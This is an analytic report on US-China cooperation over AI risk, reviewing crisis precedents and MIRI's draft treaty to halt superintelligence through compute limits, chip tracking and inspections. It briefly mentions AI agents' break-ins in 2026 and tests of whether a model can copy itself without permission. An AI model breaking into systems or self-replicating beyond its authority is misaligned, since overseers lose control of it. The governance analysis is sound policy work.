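A crisis does not always lead to lasting international cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter international banking standards, with the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed more than 7 million people by official counts but left few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats. They find that four conditions were present in 2008 and largely missing in the pandemic. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to the AI agents' break-ins of 2026.

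| Condition | 2008 | COVID-19 | AI break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers suffer alike | Yes | Global harm, but governments competed for vaccines and blamed each other | No, a few organisations suffered |
| Experts agree on the cause | Yes | No, the virus's origin remained in dispute | Largely, after investigation |
| Capable institutions already exist | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | The World Health Organization, without enforcement powers | Safety institutes, but no joint body with China |
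| Someone has authority to act quickly | Yes | Mainly within each country | Mainly within each country |

By this standard, the break-ins were unlikely to produce more than a modest agreement, such as the US-China incident channel. A larger AI accident could still resemble the pandemic more than the banking crisis. If an American or Chinese company had built the failed system, the other country's government would be tempted to blame its rival instead of recognising a shared weakness. Agreeing early on how to investigate an incident could therefore be more useful than another statement of principle.

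The WannaCry attack of 2017 is a further warning. Malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million and led to better cyber defences there, but it produced little international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared procedures.

### What two or three governments could prepare in secret

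Setting up contact points would be the easiest preparation. Each government could name an office, a deputy and a secure line, then exchange test messages. A few dozen people would need to know about the arrangement. Hospitals and AI companies would have to know where to report incidents within their own country, but governments could publish those instructions without revealing the foreign contact.

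Thresholds need more work. Suppose American and Chinese experts agree to test whether a model is too good at copying itself without permission by giving it ten attempts in a sealed network, and to count three or more successes as crossing the threshold. If the model's true success rate is 20%, each government has a 32% chance of seeing it cross, so the two would reach opposite verdicts about 44% of the time even if both tested honestly. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30 successes, they would disagree only about 2% of the time. Experts could find and fix such problems privately, using models that anyone can download.

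They could also exchange plans for what each side would do in an emergency. Mengesha proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan would state which event would make the filer act, how, and with what resources. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed restricted. Governments could exchange similar plans. For example, if a model from one country spread to computers in the other, the plan might be for the first country's government to send, within six hours, the technical details needed to find and remove it. Exchanging such plans would make each side less uncertain about how the other would respond. Mengesha also wants companies to put up money that they would lose if they failed to act, a safeguard that secret plans between governments would lack.

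Lawyers could prepare draft texts for several kinds of crisis and mark the passages still in dispute. An unaccepted draft is not an agreement, so the US duty to report agreements to Congress would not normally apply until officials accepted the text.

Developing inspection methods is the hardest of these preparations to do well in secret. Engineers from two countries could build a small test data centre and see whether inspectors can detect a forbidden training run without learning how the model works. But if only two small teams try to cheat a method, both may miss its flaws. The Venice signatories wanted researchers from many countries to develop verification methods and try to break them, so that governments would trust the results (IDAIS). Governments could follow that advice for the basic technology and keep secret only where and how they intend to use it.

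### What they could not carry out in secret

Carrying out restrictions involves far more people than drafting them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. Twenty people would have an 82% chance of keeping it for the year, but 200 people would have only a 13% chance.

A limit on training would quickly reach that size. Companies would have to know which training runs to stop, and their engineers, investors and chip suppliers would notice the change. An American company could also challenge the order in court. China could probably hide its part better than the United States, which would make a secret limit even less attractive to Americans worried about Chinese cheating. Governments could more easily keep limits secret on military systems they run themselves, but the other side would find it very hard to check compliance.

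Foreign inspectors would be just as hard to hide. They would need access to private buildings and cooperation from company staff, and under US export rules even showing some technology to a foreign national can require a licence. Access is politically sensitive even between allies. According to CNA, the Trump administration blocked American AI companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests, and lifted the block only in October 2026. Chinese inspectors would face much stronger opposition.

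A private promise also could not reliably bind the next government. This matters more for AI than it did for the missiles in Turkey, because the restraint would have to last for years. Companies that wanted to resume training would press a new president to drop the promise. A lasting limit would therefore need public law or at least a published commitment.

### Excluded states, collusion and leaks

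States that took no part in drafting an agreement may reject it. Developing countries had little say in the banking rules that affected them after the 2008 financial crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the same could happen after an AI crisis. The governments left out might include some that host the chip factories or data centres the agreement depends on.

The two largest powers could answer this by settling only the terms they need from each other and leaving other countries' obligations open. Kigali's separate timetables show how that can work. A wider group of countries may also be less hostile than their public disagreements suggest. The Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation, found that countries including the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa are adopting increasingly complementary approaches to the most severe AI risks, according to ICT4Peace's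 *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026). But even with similar policies, the other countries might still reject a text from Washington and Beijing, so the drafters would have to consult them before presenting it as final.

Secret plans can also look like collusion. After the Geneva meetings became public, *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) presented them as covert dealings with experts from institutions backed by the Chinese state. Telling governments in advance, as the organisers reportedly did, protects participants from the charge that they acted without their governments' knowledge, but it does not reassure voters who distrust those governments. Briefing senior legislators from both parties in confidence would help more, but it would also make leaks more likely.

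A government could also use the talks as cover for racing, by sounding cooperative in private while its companies sped up. Talks alone cannot expose this, because a racing government can take part without giving anything up. The best protection is for no side to slow down in return for an unverified promise. Contact points and shared testing methods are safe in this respect because they remain useful even if the other side is insincere, but a secret promise to hold back on training would not be.

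Participants take the danger of leaks seriously. Before a closed meeting of American and Chinese experts in Thailand in May 2024, the retired US general Jack Shanahan and another participant asked DefenseScoop (2024) to delay its story to "protect the process". Contacts continued after the Geneva leak, which is somewhat reassuring. The two governments held their own talks four months later, and an Anthropic researcher signed the IDAIS statements in Venice and Shanghai. But those experts had few secrets to lose, whereas a leaked government draft would show voters and rivals what each side was willing to concede. Negotiators could leave out the most sensitive concessions until leaders were ready to use the text, but they would then have more to settle when the crisis came.

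## A proposed agreement led by the United States and China to halt advanced AI

In November 2025 the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a draft agreement to stop work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles with commentary and is the most detailed plan so far for a demanding agreement that two states would start. The team thinks superintelligence built with present methods would plausibly lead to human extinction, so the halt would last until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

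### Two governments with a veto each

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates monitoring. Every new decision would need both governments' consent, and either could veto the technical body. If delay would be dangerous, the head of that body could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

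Other states would join as ordinary parties, with the same duties but no vote. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could also invite some of them to its discussions or make them full members. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

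The team keeps the Council small so it can update the rules quickly as the technology changes. If each member had an independent 90% chance of approving an urgent change, two members would both approve it 81% of the time, but ten would all approve it only 35% of the time. The team also thinks that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, so the structure reflects the influence they already have.

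### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (*FLOP*), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data and would allow only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

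The ban on *post-training*, the further training of an existing model, starts at a lower threshold of 10²³. Companies have already released the files of many powerful models and cannot recall them, but large changes to those models would still need many chips.

These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by the middle of the year. Companies could keep running such models, and the technical body could exempt training runs above the limit for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

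The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two training limits, and the draft appendix's estimate of when authorities would have registered all clusters of each size.

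| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² | Time to 10²⁴ | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Article V gives states 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit, but the appendix allows more time for the smallest ones. A government that followed the appendix's timetable for those clusters could be in breach of Article V for about 20 months.

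Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely. But every transfer of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the Council's consent, because a state could otherwise join, build up its own production and then leave.

Limits on computing power would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to need less of it. The team cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in just over four years, too few to be monitored. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips.

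The proposed agreement also bans research on training AI across many scattered sites. A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips could together reach the 10²⁴ limit in about a week if software could coordinate them without loss.

The research ban would be the hardest part to reconcile with American law. The commentary's main precedent is a 1946 law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person discovers it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

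### How each side would check the other

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them use as much as a small city, and satellites can see their power lines and waste heat. The team thinks intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. To find these small clusters, governments would rely on sales records, informers and interviews with technicians.

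At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training from *inference*, the running of a finished model. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so slower cables could allow inference while preventing large training runs. Inspectors could also use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to check that the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Secure monitoring devices built into the chips could later replace some inspectors, but the team expects them to take another two to five years to develop.

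A halt also somewhat eases the secrecy problem in arms inspections. Inspectors would mostly need to confirm that no large training run was under way, which they could do without learning how a company trains its best models. Inspecting medium-sized runs would still expose code and data to a rival's officials, and military data centres would need special arrangements.

American and Chinese officials would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing scientists and placing auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Members would protect people who reported violations and offer them asylum.

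The weakest point is the procedure for inspecting a suspected secret site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, but only after the Council had approved the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The team modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, though under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The Council would also have to agree before it could declare that a member had broken the rules, so either country could block a finding against itself.

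Each government would still have its own spies and satellites, and monitoring at declared sites would not require a new vote each time. Many US-Soviet agreements worked with little more verification than this, but they mostly covered missiles and launchers, which were easier to count than computer chips. An automatic right to a few inspections a year would make the proposed agreement considerably stronger.

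### Who would have to join

The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. A bilateral halt could therefore delay advanced AI, but not for decades.

The draft has no minimum participation clause. A clause requiring the United States, China and the main chip-making states to join before the agreement took effect would reassure each of them that the others were bound, but it would also let any one of them delay the agreement.

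Joining could be attractive to a country without an advanced AI industry. Members could buy chips and run existing models under supervision, while outsiders would lose access to both. Unlike America's export controls on China, this penalty would end when the country joined. Wealthier members would also help poorer ones pay for monitoring.

The Netherlands would have more to lose. The United States and China could each veto any sale of ASML's machines, including sales to other members, and the Dutch government would have no vote unless the Council added it. South Korea and Japan would face similar limits on their equipment makers. All three countries have reason to demand seats before joining, which would make the Council larger and slower than the team intends.

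Nobody could offer the United States or China a comparable reward, since they control most of what the agreement would share, so they would join only out of fear. The team acknowledges that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, but argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade a government that understood it. In the stability calculation set out earlier, a leader who expects an 80% chance of winning the race would join only if the risk were above about 17%. A 10% risk would therefore persuade such a leader only if they saw extinction as much worse than defeat by a rival. That view is reasonable, but it is not how Trump has talked about the race.

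### The comparison with wartime alliances

To answer the objection that rivals would never cooperate so closely, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to alliances between enemies who faced a greater danger. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. At its peak, the Second World War also cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly output, so states can accept enormous costs when frightened enough.

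The essay prefers this comparison to one with nuclear non-proliferation, which aims to keep a dangerous technology from additional states or terrorists. The proposed halt would bind the superpowers as well. It would also need to do more than deter people, because some leaders and companies might gamble on superintelligence whatever the risk.

MIRI concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A critic could say that the threat from superintelligence is unclear, does not come from a foreign enemy and may be impossible to defeat. MIRI answers that the danger will become clearer with time, and hopes this will happen soon enough to act. It also accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

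These limits seriously weaken the analogy. In 1941 Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union, and an ally that contributed too little still wanted Germany to lose. Under a halt, each member would have to restrain itself, and one that secretly kept developing advanced AI might gain a decisive lead over the others. Arms control agreements usually face this problem, and sharing an enemy does not remove it.

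Another difficulty is that a halt might have to last for several decades, while the longest of the essay's seven alliances lasted ten years by the essay's own dates. A successful halt would also hide the danger that justified it, so after ten quiet years a new president or party leader might well decide that the warnings had been exaggerated.

The analogy is more useful for showing how quickly governments can change their minds. Winston Churchill had long opposed communism, but he backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany attacked it. A frightening AI accident could have a similar effect if both governments agreed on its cause.

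### Research and companies outside the agreement

A MIRI post lists several ways that states that refuse to join could undermine the halt. They could develop superintelligence themselves, make training cheaper, or attract researchers and companies from member states. Their companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for safety and monitoring. A member could also move forbidden work abroad in secret. Even a harmless outsider would make surveillance more expensive, and this would burden small countries that joined early the most.

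The agreement's main defence against countries that don't join is to deny them chips. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no other country could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips other countries already had would gradually break down or become obsolete.

How long this would work depends on how quickly research reduces the computation needed to train a dangerous system. Suppose an outside state has 1,000 H100s and the training takes 10²⁷ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration. The state would need about 32 years. If the computation required fell by two-thirds each year, the state could wait three years and then finish in just over one. If the research ban slowed the decline to one-third each year, the state would have to wait about eight years for the same reduction.

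MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years to overcome its disadvantage by research alone. This is plausible for steady progress, because most of the leading researchers work in countries that would be members. A single large discovery is harder to rule out. The draft's commentary cites an estimate that the transformer, the design on which current language models depend, saved about two years of ordinary progress.

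A company that moved abroad could not easily take its chips. Members would have to announce chip transfers 14 days ahead and get approval from the technical body, which would normally refuse transfers to outsiders. The company's knowledge would be easier to move, since a few dozen experienced people and some files might be enough to start a serious project. The draft forbids members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere. MIRI would add the threat of arrest for people who continue their research abroad, and paid work in safer fields for those who stop. The offer of work may be more effective, because the threat of arrest would do little to deter someone who does not plan to return.

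If sanctions failed, any member could take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A member could take them only as a last resort, and would have to explain them publicly and promise to stop once the danger had passed. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The draft bases these actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter.

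States outside the agreement would not have accepted that interpretation, and many lawyers would dispute it unless an attack was imminent. The threat to bomb data centres would also be least credible against the outsiders that could do most harm, such as Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons. The coalition would need to persuade such states to join early, since it could hardly force them to later.

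Leaving the agreement would be harder than never joining. A member would have to give 12 months' notice, then disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. This requirement would discourage a small state from joining to acquire chips and then withdrawing, but it would be much harder to enforce against the United States, which would have to give up most of the world's AI computing power to use its right to withdraw. The commentary acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

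### Power, duration and a slower alternative

An agreement that gives two governments control over the world's computing power could outlast its purpose or be used for other ends. American and Chinese inspectors would decide whether a university in Brazil could do a medium-sized training run. Governments would also gain powers to watch their own researchers and restrict what they publish. The team replies that without a halt, a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is distant, the surveillance would begin now for a danger that might be decades away.

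The draft is vague about how the halt would end. The team suggests several conditions for lifting it, such as a safety field with years of proven success, strong protection against misuse and a jointly monitored project to continue development. The articles include none of these conditions and give the agreement unlimited duration. Because the Council decides by consensus, one government could keep the limits in place after the other thought them unnecessary. The team could fairly answer that nobody can write a safety test today for technology that does not exist. A duty to review the limits against published criteria would still give members more reason to believe the halt was temporary.

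Some people who want the United States and China to control AI jointly would rather slow development than stop it. They argue that more capable models, kept under careful control, could help solve the safety problem, and that a ban on AI research would delay safety research too. They also doubt that governments would maintain a halt for decades. The team answers that early systems may be unable to do the hardest safety work or impossible to trust with it, and that systems capable enough to help may already be dangerous. Its draft agreement exempts safety evaluations, but not a general programme of building stronger models to study.

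Neither side can prove its case before someone builds the systems in question. The slower approach would require less of each government, but its inspectors would have to judge whether each new model was safe enough to build, while inspectors enforcing a halt would mainly have to count operations and chips. Both plans would require locating chips and verifying how owners use them, so governments could begin that work before choosing a plan.

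Some of the team's assumptions are already becoming outdated. The team wrote in its commentary that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research just by being run. If newer models can, allowing companies to keep using them would no longer be safe, and inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how companies train them. By mid-2026, people inside the leading companies were publicly worried about this kind of automated research.

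### Milder calls from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic later supported it as companies, Notebookcheck reports.

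The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They say that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for anyone to stop or pause. The blogger thezvi endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reads it as preparation for future coordination. The day after the letter, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

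Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Companies can admit evaluators without a treaty, but coordinating their pace would probably need government approval, because competition law could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion.

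The US government had already shown that it could restrict American models before the letter appeared. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. These measures affected who could use finished models but did not limit training. The government imposed them for national security and did not ask China to do the same.

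President Trump has shown little interest in pacing. Two days after Amodei's essay, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that he had rejected other guardrails. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that on 29 September he and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, but the accord has no legal force.

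The employees addressed their letter only to Washington, so Beijing had no request to answer. Xi Jinping's call in November for coordination on safety and human control is compatible with pacing, but the Chinese account of his meeting with Trump does not mention slowing development. China would have reason to fear a slowdown that preserved the American lead. A pacing agreement would probably have to give China something in return, such as supervised access to chips.

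In September, the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, which resemble parts of the draft's early stages. Those stages include secure communication and advance notice of large training runs, and the first also includes research on verification. The United States could meet much of the employees' request by funding that research and inviting Chinese engineers to test the results, without accepting any limit on American companies.
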